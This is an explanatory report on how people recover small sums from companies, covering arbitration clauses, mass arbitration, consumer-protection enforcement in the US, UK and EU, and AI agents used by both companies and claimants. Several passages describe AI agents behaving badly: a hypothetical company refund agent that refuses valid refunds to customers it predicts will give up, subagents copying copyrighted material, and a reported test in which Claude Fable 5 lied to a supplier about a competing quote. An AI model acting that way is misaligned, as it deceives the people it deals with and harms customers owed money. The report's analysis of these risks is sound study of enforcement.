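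The majority pointed out that AT&T's terms were unusually generous. A customer would get at least $7,500 if an arbitrator awarded her more than AT&T's last offer. But AT&T could avoid paying the $7,500 by giving $30 to anyone who asked for arbitration, so the promise mainly helped the few customers who complained.

Two years later the Court went further in *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant*. Restaurants and other merchants accused American Express of abusing its market power. Proving this would have required an expert study costing at least several hundred thousand dollars, but no merchant could recover more than about $40,000. The Court enforced the waiver anyway, reasoning that the right to pursue a claim doesn't guarantee that pursuing it will be worth the expense. A victim therefore can't escape a class waiver by showing that her claim is too small to bring alone.

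In *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500*, Horton (2025) collected 582 arbitration clauses from the 500 largest American companies and found that 77 percent expressly barred class actions. More than 80 percent of the companies that deal with consumers required arbitration in at least some contracts. In one of Horton's examples, a delivery driver sued Walmart for $17.8 million on behalf of herself and 14,506 others, or about $1,200 each. Six months later her case went to arbitration, presumably for her claim alone.

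### Thousands of claims at once

Lawyers have used these clauses against the companies that wrote them. In mass arbitration, they sign up thousands of people and file a separate claim for each at the same time. The company's contract usually requires it to pay a fee for every claim. Glover's *Mass Arbitration* (2022) describes how more than 12,500 Uber drivers filed claims that would have cost Uber $18.75 million in filing fees.

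The food delivery company DoorDash had to pay $1,900 in arbitration fees for each claim against it, and each courier paid $300, according to JD Supra's *Be Careful What You Wish For, DoorDash*. Faced with 5,010 claims, DoorDash tried to go back to court. The judge ordered it to pay $9.5 million in fees and noted the irony that it was asking for a class-wide lawsuit after denying its couriers one. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that companies brought mass arbitration on themselves by insisting that people arbitrate. Horton reports that Amazon dropped its consumer arbitration clause after about 75,000 claims, which presumably made it easier for customers to bring the later class action over returns.

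Fees vary between arbitration providers. *Wallrich v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, gives the fee scale that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) used in 2020 when many consumers filed together. A company paid $300 for each of the first 500 claims, $225 for each of the next 1,000, $150 for each of the next 1,500 and $75 for each claim after that. The filing fees for the $30 refunds would be as follows.

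| Customers who file | Refunds at stake | Company's filing fees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| 4,000 | $120,000 | $675,000 |
| 21,000 | $630,000 | $1,950,000 |
| 100,000 | $3,000,000 | $7,875,000 |

If everyone filed, the fees alone would be more than twice the refunds. But if only the 4,000 persistent customers filed, the company would still be about $2.1 million ahead. Refusing refunds would remain profitable until about 21,000 customers filed.

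Mass arbitration reaches only those who sign up, as the class-action website ClassActionU notes, and finding 21,000 people would be hard. Each customer would also have to pay a filing fee of at least $50 to recover $30. A law firm could advance those fees, but it would spend more than $1 million on claims worth $630,000 and rely on the company to settle. Mass arbitration works much better when a statute gives each victim hundreds or thousands of dollars.

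In the *Wallrich* case, 50,000 customers accused Samsung of breaking an Illinois privacy law. Samsung refused to pay $4.125 million in arbitration fees, and the AAA closed all but 14 of the cases. Those 14 claimants lived in California, where a company risks heavy penalties if it doesn't pay on time. A trial judge ordered Samsung to pay for the others as well, but a federal appeals court reversed the order in 2024, noting that the customers could have advanced Samsung's share themselves. They could still go to court, though the Harvard comment raises the concern that companies can now insist on arbitration and then decline to pay for it.

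### How companies rewrote their terms

Companies have also changed their contracts to make mass arbitration cheaper or slower. Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025) reports that Snap moved to an arbitration provider whose rules don't leave the company with most of the fees. Terms used by the dating company Match let either side take a claim to small claims court instead. OpenAI's terms group large numbers of similar claims into batches. Older providers have competed to keep corporate clients, and in 2024 the AAA sharply reduced the fees companies pay when 25 or more people file together.

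Handling claims in batches can save everyone money by settling common questions in a few test cases, but it can also make people wait. If 4,000 customers each have a $30 claim, and the contract lets them proceed 50 at a time, with each batch taking six months, the last customers would wait 40 years.

*Mass Arbitrations in 2025* (2026), by O'Melveny, a law firm that advises companies, reports that courts tend to reject terms that delay most claims indefinitely. They usually accept terms that resolve several batches at once, or that follow a few test cases with mediation for everyone. In August 2025 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a scheme whose long delays would have discouraged claims, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had urged it to uphold such procedures. In *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment*, the same court had earlier rejected the rules of New Era ADR, a provider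 that Ticketmaster had chosen. It objected in part because the rules gave no right to obtain evidence and let test cases serve as precedent against other customers. The Supreme Court left that decision in place in October 2025.

In its brief in another appeal, *Rios v. HRB Digital* (2026), the Retail Litigation Center defends test cases as the way to make mass arbitration fair to both sides. Companies have a legitimate complaint about some mass filings. According to O'Melveny, the games company Sega received a single invoice for $39 million after lawyers filed 19,541 claims, many of which Sega said were duplicates or obvious frauds. A fee due before anyone has looked at the evidence puts as much pressure on an honest company as on a dishonest one.

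Some companies have given up arbitration. Major League Baseball's online business removed its clause in 2024, and in March 2026 a judge rejected 5,628 customers' attempt to make it arbitrate because they had not shown that the old clause still applied (Bloomberg Law's *MLB Beats Mass-Arbitration Effort by Video-Privacy Claimants* (2026)). A company can thus choose arbitration when customers would prefer a class action, then return to the courts when arbitration becomes expensive.

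### American laws against unfair practices

A regulator can act without waiting for customers to bring claims. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial injury.

The closest precedent is *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1988. Orkin, a pest control company, had promised customers that their annual fee would never rise. It then raised the fee for more than 200,000 of them and collected over $7 million extra. Orkin argued that this was at most a breach of contract, but the court upheld the FTC's finding that breaking so many contracts was an unfair practice. It also held that Orkin's state of mind was irrelevant. On this reasoning, the 100,000 refusals would probably break the law even if nobody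 at the company intended them.

The FTC and state governments still bring cases about small sums. In October 2026 they sued the discount chain Dollar General for allegedly charging more at the checkout than the price on the shelf. They say this went on for years despite tens of thousands of complaints, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (October 26* (2026). The following month the landlord Progress Residential agreed to a proposed settlement of nearly $50 million over practices that allegedly included wrongly keeping tenants' deposits.

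Recovering money for consumers is harder for the FTC than proving a violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could no longer use its main route to federal court to recover that money. If the agency relies on Section 5 alone, it must now usually win an internal case first, then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The company could argue that its agent had a sensible reason for every refusal.

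The FTC has more power over subscriptions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) requires online sellers to explain recurring charges, get the customer's consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can go straight to court to seek refunds and penalties from companies that break the law. Shutterstock, which licenses stock photos, agreed in May 2026 to pay $35 million to settle claims about its subscriptions, according to National Law Review's *FTC’s Shutterstock Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of Auto-Renewal Practices*. Federal law therefore gives the subscriber a better chance of getting her $15 a month back than it gives the customer with the headphones.

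In October 2024 the FTC tried to clarify the rules for subscriptions with a "click to cancel" rule, which would have made cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before most of it took effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for rules with large effects (Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026)). In March 2026 the FTC began again, publishing a notice without a draft rule and asking whether a new one was needed (Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026)). By September it had announced neither a replacement nor a timetable, according to Mondaq's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), though about 30 states had their own subscription laws.

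New York City began enforcing its own click-to-cancel rule on 1 October 2026. A company that breaks it may have to refund everything it charged after the customer's first attempt to cancel, according to National Law Review's *New York City Adopts Click-to-Cancel Subscription Rule* (2026). This would help a subscriber who can show when she first tried to cancel.

### Britain and the European Union

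Until April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to take a company to court for breaking consumer law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can decide the case itself, order the company to compensate customers and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The government chose to bring in the Act's new rules on subscriptions later.

A fine based on turnover deters large companies more than small ones. If the company sells a million pairs of $30 headphones and nothing else, its turnover is $30 million and the largest fine is about $3 million. Repaying the 96,000 customers who gave up would cost another $2.88 million. Refusing refunds would still be profitable on average unless the chance of having to pay both was at least 47 percent. A company with ten times the turnover would face a maximum fine of $30 million, and a chance of about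 8 percent would be enough to remove the profit.

EU law comes closer to describing what an agent might do. Its directive on unfair commercial practices treats heavy or disproportionate obstacles to using a contractual right as a sign of an aggressive practice. It also bans insurers from demanding irrelevant documents, or systematically ignoring letters, to discourage people from claiming. British law contains similar provisions. An agent that asks for one more document because it has learned that this makes honest customers give up would risk breaking the law in either system.

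In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that giving false information to a single customer could be a misleading practice, whether or not the company meant to mislead him. The cable company UPC had given a wrong date to a Hungarian customer who wanted to cancel his contract, which cost him less than €20.

Since 2023, approved consumer organisations and public bodies have been able to sue on behalf of groups of consumers across the EU. They can ask a court to stop a practice without proving that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and they can also ask for refunds. But each country decides whether consumers are included automatically or have to sign up, and people who live in another country always have to sign up. If 4 percent of customers sign up, a group action over the refunds would recover $120,000 of the $3 million.

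Since 19 June 2026, most businesses that sell to EU consumers online have also had to provide a withdrawal function, a clearly labelled button for backing out of a purchase within the legal cooling-off period, which is usually 14 days. When a customer uses it, the company must send her a confirmation that shows when she withdrew. This dated record makes it harder for the agent to say that it never received her request, but it doesn't force the company to pay. The function doesn't cover a subscriber who cancels after a year.

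### Small businesses as victims

Most of the British and European rules protect only people who buy for private purposes, so the café with the missing coffee machine would have to rely mainly on its contract.

American law can treat small businesses as victims of unfair practices. In October 2026 the FTC and seven states sued Toast, which sells payment systems and software to restaurants, over hidden fees and obstacles to cancelling. The complaint says Toast kept charging customers who tried to cancel while it passed them between departments (Crowell & Moring's *Federal, State, And Local Regulators Sue Toast Over B2B Advertising And Subscriptions* (2026)). Toast rejects the allegations and argues that the law doesn't apply to contracts it negotiates with businesses (RTTNews' *Toast Sued By FTC And States Over Hidden Fees* (2026)).

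Winning such a case doesn't always get businesses their money back. Riverside Payments, another payment company accused of misleading small businesses, agreed to a proposed judgment of about $32 million but would pay only $600,000, less than 2 percent of that amount, because it can't afford more.

The freelance designer is in a weaker position than Toast's customers because she sells to the company that owes her money. The FTC sometimes protects people who sell their labor, as it did with Amazon Flex drivers, but it is unlikely to pursue one unpaid $50. New York's law for freelancers can double the damages for late payment, but only if the client agreed to pay at least $800, usually counting all work over four months. Her $250 logo wouldn't qualify by itself.

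### When no person decided

AI agents complicate the question of who acted deliberately. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that human agents who misbehave can be fined or prosecuted, but software agents can't. The law therefore has to influence the agent through the company that uses it or the developer that built it.

Ordinary damages don't depend on fault. Intent matters mainly for stronger remedies, such as punitive damages or disgorgement, and for fraud prosecutions, but there may be no memo to prove that intent.

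Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an agent's independence can shield the people behind it from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, and the user never asked for any copying. They propose that courts examine how the agent worked in order to judge the people responsible. The goals it pursued would be evidence of their intent, what it could predict would be evidence of their foresight, and its safeguards would be evidence of the care they took.

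The agent's goals may be the least useful evidence about the refunds, since an honest refund agent also tries to save money. Its predictions could be much more useful. If its records show that it estimated which customers would give up and refused them refunds, a court would have something close to the missing memo. If the company replied that nobody read those records, it would still have trouble claiming that it took reasonable care, since it saved $3 million and could have had people check 400 refusals at $20 each, or $8,000 in total.

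New York City has taken a simpler approach. Three of its agencies announced in October 2026 that a company can't avoid responsibility "because of reliance on an algorithm, AI, or other technology", according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). This makes the company responsible for the refusals, but it doesn't show that they were deliberate.

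### Proving the pattern

If the agent gives each customer a different reason, the company will say that a blurred photo, a wrong label and a return one day late have nothing in common.

That defence has worked before. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action by about 1.5 million women over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions without a common reason. An agent might make such a case easier to bring, because if one model with one set of instructions made all 100,000 decisions, customers could argue that they all faced the same policy.

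They would still need to show that the policy was wrong. A real company would also have refused some invalid refund claims. Suppose it refused 125,000 claims, and an investigator has people examine a random sample of 400. If 320 of those refusals were wrong, the company probably refused between about 95,000 and 105,000 valid claims. The investigator can estimate the total without settling every case, but a court will still want a fair way to decide which customers get paid.

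The investigator could also run the agent again. Suppose it refused to pay a customer with few previous orders, giving her blurred photo as the reason. The investigator could resubmit the same message and photo with the history of a customer who buys often and complains loudly. If the agent now pays, the blurred photo was at most part of the reason. Repeating this for 1,000 refusals would show how much the customer's history mattered. Nobody could do this with clerks, because they would remember the first case and know that someone was watching.

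This works only if the company has kept the right records. A transcript shows what the agent told the customer, but rerunning the decision also requires the model version, its instructions and the data it was given. The agent's written reasoning would also help, although it may leave out what influenced the decision.

In October 2026 New York City proposed a rule that would make companies keep machine-readable records of automated customer service for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. The rule would cover conversations about refunds and cancellations. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) says companies would also have to keep contracts and licences for the systems they use, but airlines and national banks would be exempt. The records may not be complete enough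 to rerun an agent's decisions.

Someone also has to be able to get the records. A customer in small claims court usually can't demand the files on 100,000 other people, and a customer in arbitration may not be allowed to either. A class action gives lawyers much wider access, as the patients suing UnitedHealth have found, and regulators can demand documents before they sue. Logs therefore help most in class actions, which class waivers prevent, and in cases that regulators have time to bring.

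### Is the existing law enough?

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it already covers most of this conduct. *Orkin* shows that breaking many small contracts can be an unfair practice, and neither Section 5 nor the EU rules require proof of intent. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that the agency protects consumers most "when we take bad actors to court and win judgments", rather than by spending years on rules (Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026)). The fate of the click-to-cancel rule supports him. On this view, regulators mainly need more investigators, including some who can examine an agent.

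New rules could also fail to help customers. The New York proposal would require companies to let customers reach a person in one step. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that this will help if that person has to follow a script or has no authority to pay, and warns that companies may raise prices to cover the cost. Steven Fulop, who leads a business group in the city, asks how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem.

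Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer commissioner and former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, is less confident in the existing rules. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, quotes him as saying that companies "hid behind technology" to obstruct refunds and that he expects AI to make this worse. The city's proposed rule would presume that a company had acted deceptively if its automated system offered no way to reach a person, unless the company could show otherwise. Investigators wouldn't have to prove the agent's intent. A separate proposal, the POWER Act, would let consumers and small businesses themselves sue over unfair practices.

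The size of the penalty matters as much as the wording of the rules. If a regulator only makes the company repay the customers who gave up, refusing refunds remains profitable unless the chance of being caught is at least about 97 percent. If regulators catch one company in ten, they need to add a penalty of about $25 million, or $249 per refusal, to make refusing unprofitable. Penalties in New York City start at $525 per violation, which would be more than enough if officials counted each refusal separately. The FTC can't impose a penalty for an ordinary first violation of Section 5.

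American law therefore looks close to adequate for subscriptions, because regulators can already seek both refunds and penalties. It looks weaker for withheld refunds, and more money for investigators wouldn't fix that by itself, because they would still struggle to make the company pay more than it kept. European and British law covers withheld refunds better, but it is too early to know how often regulators will use their new powers against patterns this small.

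An audit could help settle the disagreement. Researchers could take 400 refusals from each of 50 companies that use agents, including some that no regulator has investigated, and count how many were wrong. If wrongful refusals were rare, or fell soon after a regulator acted against a competitor, that would support the case for relying on existing law. If they stayed common for years at companies that no regulator had investigated, it would be hard to argue that the threat of enforcement was working.

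Recent changes in the law also allow comparisons. Researchers could check whether cancellations became faster in New York City after October 2026 than in places without a similar rule. They could also compare companies that dropped their class waivers, as Amazon did, with companies that kept them. If refunds improved only at the companies that dropped them, the waivers would probably be a bigger problem than the regulators' budgets.

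## Whether AI help for claimants raises compensation enough

Customers would depend less on regulators if they could easily recover small sums themselves. In the refund example, the company spends 20 cents to have its agent refuse a refund, and a customer could probably have an agent request one for about the same price. Optimists therefore expect customers' use of AI to narrow the enforcement gap.

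### An agent that keeps asking

People drop a $30 claim mainly because pursuing it takes time. An agent could find the receipt in the customer's email, quote the return policy to the company, and write again every week until it pays. If each attempt costs 20 cents, asking for $30 is worthwhile even with a 1 percent chance of success.

An agent may help most with charges that people don't notice. In the earlier example of 1,000 subscribers whom a company kept charging after they cancelled, 300 asked for a refund and 249 got one. If everyone had an agent that read their bank statements and asked for a refund, and the company still granted 83 percent of requests, 830 people would get refunds.

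In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to become "consumers of law", meaning that they will use contracts and courts to pursue their goals. In one example, a start-up's agent buys market data that never arrives, then demands a refund or sues. Kolt notes that an agent has no right to sue in its own name and might have to hire a person to help. This limit matters less when a customer seeks a refund, because she can sign the court form her agent filled in.

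Customers' agents might also make reputation work better. If thousands of agents pooled their records, a customer could check, before buying, how often a company refuses valid returns.

Insurance may offer even more room for improvement. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12 percent of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals in 2023, though about four in five appeals succeeded. Services that draft appeals or cancel subscriptions already exist, but there seems to be little independent evidence of how much money they recover. If such services doubled the number of appeals, more than three-quarters of refusals would still go unchallenged. If half of the extra appeals succeeded, insurers would reverse about 15 percent of all refusals, up from about 10 percent.

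### Better complaints

The best evidence that AI helps claimants comes from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to companies for a reply. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if a commercial detection program gave a probability of at least 99 percent that it was. The share counted as AI-written rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to 9.8 percent in March 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), using a different method, puts the share at 17.7 percent by August 2024.

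Companies gave some kind of relief for 49.3 percent of the complaints probably written by AI and 39.9 percent of those probably written by a person. But people who use AI may differ from others in ways that affect their chances. To allow for this, Shin and colleagues used differences in internet access and English proficiency between postal areas, and estimated that AI itself raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

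That estimate assumes that, after adjusting for income, education and similar factors, internet access and English proficiency affect relief only by changing how many people use AI. This is a strong assumption, since a complaint in poor English might fail for that reason alone. Three online experiments, with 1,010 participants in total, make the result more convincing. In them, AI improved a complaint's chances by presenting the same facts better.

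Relief often means something other than money, such as a corrected credit report. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies paid money in response to fewer than 1 percent of complaints in 2025, though the share was 12 percent for credit cards and 10 percent for bank accounts. The payouts are also much larger than $30, averaging $1,470 per successful complaint in a study of nearly two million complaints since 2014, described in Ballard Spahr's *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025).

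Shin and colleagues also studied only people who had already complained. If AI raised the success rate of the 300 subscribers who asked for a refund by 6.9 points, about 21 more of them would be repaid. If all 1,000 subscribers asked, 581 more would be repaid. For small debts, therefore, an agent that notices wrong charges could be far more useful than one that improves complaint letters.

The advantage of a better letter may also shrink. Companies used to be able to infer from a clear, well-argued complaint that the writer had put in some effort and would probably persist. Once anyone can produce one in seconds, companies can infer much less from it about who will give up.

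### More lawsuits, but not over small sums

Americans without lawyers are filing more federal lawsuits. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) examines civil cases in 89 federal court districts, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. Prisoners' petitions, the comparison group, showed no similar rise. The timing fits the spread of AI, but the paper doesn't claim to prove that AI caused the increase.

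The increase was largest in types of case where the plaintiff has to write a complaint from scratch. California's small claims courts, where a customer would be most likely to sue over $30, use a one-page form, and filings there did not rise through mid-2025.

Zhang and colleagues offer a simple model that helps explain the difference. In their model, someone sues without a lawyer if the value of the claim, multiplied by the chance of winning, is at least the cost of drafting it. If the customer has an 80 percent chance of winning and drafting takes $40 worth of her time, the claim has to be worth at least $50. If AI halves the drafting cost, the threshold falls to $25, and a $30 claim becomes worth filing.

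But she also has to attend a hearing. If that takes another $40 worth of her time, the threshold with AI is $75. To lower it further, AI would also have to save her the trip to court, perhaps because the court holds hearings online or decides small cases on documents alone. The California figures also end before most people had access to an agent that could handle a whole claim, so later figures may differ.

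Filing more lawsuits doesn't necessarily mean winning more of them. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) searched complaints by people without lawyers for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that AI tends to overuse. Complaints with these signs cited more law than others did. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints with these signs, compared with 53.6 percent of other complaints that plaintiffs had written without a court form. Plaintiffs in both groups rarely won when a judge or jury decided for one side.

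This doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse, because it may have encouraged people with weaker cases to sue. Cohen-Sasson also points out that if more people sue and the success rate stays the same, more people win. The complaints were mostly about civil rights or federal statutes, which are much harder to argue than a $30 refund with a receipt. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes court filings from people without lawyers that cite cases AI invented, but a refund claim hardly needs to cite case law.

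### How many customers have to claim

In the refund example, the company gains $29.80 from each refusal, and each claim costs it $50, including $20 for handling. Refusing therefore stops being profitable when about 60 percent of refused customers claim (29.80/50). AI help would have to raise the claim rate fifteenfold from the 4 percent in the example.

AI could also change the $20 handling cost, in either direction.

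| Company's cost of handling a claim | Claim rate at which refusing stops paying |
|---|---|
| $1 | 96% |
| $20 | 60% |
| $100 | 23% |

If the company's own agent can handle claims for $1 each, nearly every refused customer has to claim before the company loses money by refusing to pay. If customers' agents start formal proceedings that cost the company $100 a case, fewer than a quarter of those customers have to claim. An agent that only sends more messages may get its own customer paid, but it does little to protect other customers.

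The average claim rate can also be misleading. If every refused customer had a 70 percent chance of claiming, the company would lose $5.20 per refusal and would do better to pay everyone. But suppose half of the customers have good agents and a 95 percent chance of claiming, while the other half have a 45 percent chance. The average is still 70 percent, but the company can pay the first half and refuse the second, gaining $7.30 per refusal. With 100,000 customers, it would gain $365,000, and 27,500 customers would never get their $30.

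To do this, the company has to know roughly who has a good agent. If it refused 50,000 customers at random, half of them would have a good agent, and it would lose money. Refusing is profitable only if at least about 71 percent of the people it refuses come from the half that claims less often. As long as the company can't tell the two groups apart, customers with agents protect customers without them. That protection disappears if agents write in a recognisable style or ask for refunds from their own addresses. An agent that stayed hidden until the company refused would be harder to spot, at least the first time.

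### Who will have a capable agent

So far, AI has helped less well-off people to complain as well as the well-off. Shin and colleagues found that AI-written complaints at first spread fastest in areas where many people speak limited English, and the differences between areas had largely disappeared by 2024. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4 percent of the complaints with signs of AI writing came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2 percent of the others. But the growth in lawsuits doesn't seem to have come mainly from the poorest people. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers who had their court fees waived because they couldn't afford them fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

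Helping people to complain may not be enough to get them paid. Public Citizen's *Study finds companies treated lower-income and African-American consumers who complained to CFPB* summarises work by Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer comparing complaints from richer and poorer areas. Each sent in an equal share of the complaints, but those from low-income and African American areas were 30 percent less likely to end in a payment. The larger study that Ballard Spahr describes suggests that one reason is that people with more income and education are more likely to ask explicitly for a refund. An AI agent could easily include that request in everyone's complaint.

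It would be harder to give everyone an equally good agent. A free chatbot can write a letter for someone who already knows that a company owes her money. But to find the charge, an agent needs access to her bank account and email and has to keep working for months. People who struggle to pay their bills are less likely to buy such a service, and some who could afford it will reasonably not want to give software that much access. In the British consumer survey, people who were short of money were also more likely to let a problem go. If they are the last to get capable agents, a company could use much the same signs as before to choose whom to refuse.

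### How companies and agencies may respond

A company could refuse to deal with customers' agents. It has good reason to be careful, since someone who claims to act for a customer may be trying to steal her money or data. The CFPB lets companies send back complaints from unauthorised third parties, and in 2025 they did so about 63,200 times. In June 2026 the CFPB announced that people who create an online account must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and that anyone helping them must say so. These are sensible precautions against fraud, but each extra step the customer has to take herself brings back some of the effort the agent was meant to save.

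A company could also answer automated complaints with automated replies. In 2023 the CFPB reported that banks' chatbots often gave customers circular answers that sent them back to a list of common questions. A customer's agent wouldn't tire of this as a person would. But the two agents could argue for weeks, at a few cents a message, without getting the customer her $30. Her agent would need some way to end the argument, such as asking her card company to reverse the charge.

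Some companies might become less generous if customers' agents claimed everything the terms allowed. Many companies now promise little and often give more, as Bebchuk and Posner describe. A store might instead shorten its return period and refuse every return that was a day late. A customer might also gain $30 on a return but lose as much in late fees that companies didn't previously charge. Kolt warns more generally about "perfect enforcement", in which AI finds and penalises even the most minor breaches of the law, but is mainly worried about governments and others who control the enforcing agents.

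False claims would give honest companies a reason to become stricter too. Suppose a company normally gets 100 valid requests for a $30 refund and five false ones. If it pays them all, fraud costs it $150. If AI makes it so easy to invent a story that false requests rise to 100, fraud costs it $3,000. The company will ask for more proof, and some honest customers will give up. Agents might also invent things without being told to. Andon Labs reports that in the vending machine tests, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competing distributor.

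The CFPB's experience shows how hard it can be to separate real complaints from false ones. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, twice as many as the year before and almost 19 times as many as in 2019. About 88 percent concerned credit reports. The agency blames the increase on companies that charge people for trying to remove bad debts from their records, influencers who encourage complaints, and AI tools that can file for their users. Companies sent back about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, but a single credit bureau sent back more than 90 percent of these. That bureau may receive far more fraudulent complaints than its competitors, or it may be quicker to suspect fraud.

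*How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on the fraud consultant's blog Frank on Fraud, calculates that 43 percent of the complaint texts the CFPB has published came from templates. Those complaints aren't necessarily false, because a template can describe a real problem. FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, could not verify the CFPB's concerns and judged the figures reliable enough to show trends in the number and type of complaints.

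Some of the extra complaints seem to have worked. The three national credit bureaus reported giving non-monetary relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The CFPB says that companies had been using this category in different ways, so part of the increase may come from labelling. Some of the relief may also have removed accurate debts from credit reports.

Agencies that handle complaints often get no extra staff. The CFPB has lost nearly 40 percent of its workforce under the second Trump administration. In Britain, TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that councils and other public bodies are struggling with long, repetitive complaints written with AI, one of which ran to about 200 pages. Some of these bodies are considering word limits, standard forms, or using AI to summarise what they receive. A short form would suit the customer with the headphones,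 who only has to give the date, the amount and proof that she returned them, but it would suit someone with a complicated problem much less well.

### What would show the optimists right

More complaints would not prove that AI help raises compensation enough, as the CFPB's figures show. Complaints could fall if customers' agents were very effective, because companies would stop refusing valid refunds, so a fall would not prove the optimists wrong either.

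The share of complaints that end in payment is no better a guide. Helhoski and VanderKnyff report in *It Just Got Harder to Make a Financial Complaint (And Get Relief)* that this share fell from 4 percent in 2019 to 0.8 percent in 2025. Much of the fall probably reflects a surge in complaints about credit reports, which almost never lead to a payment. But the number of people who got money must have risen, because there were so many more complaints.

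It would be more useful to know what share of the people owed money by a company actually get it. If the optimists are right, wrongful refusals should become rarer, and a growing share of the customers still wrongly refused should eventually get their money. With the costs in the refund example, refusing would remain profitable until that share passed about 60 percent.

Train delays are a good early test, because a passenger's agent could look up every delay and fill in the claim form. The share of eligible British passengers who claimed rose from 35 percent in 2016 to 45 percent in 2025, or about one percentage point a year. At that rate it would take until almost 2040 to reach 60 percent. If agents make a difference, the share should start rising several times faster. There was no sign of this by 2025, when the share was below its 2023 level of 47 percent, but few passengers can have had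 an agent that watched for delays by then.

In the summer of 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing what people write in their complaints. Without that text, researchers can't repeat the work of Shin and colleagues to see whether complaints written with AI still do better now that such complaints are common.

The figures would also have to improve for the people who claim least, because a company that can identify them can keep refusing them even after the average has passed 60 percent. In the British consumer survey, those who claimed least included young people, the unemployed and people in poor health. If they got their money back about as often as everyone else, a company would gain much less by choosing whom to refuse.
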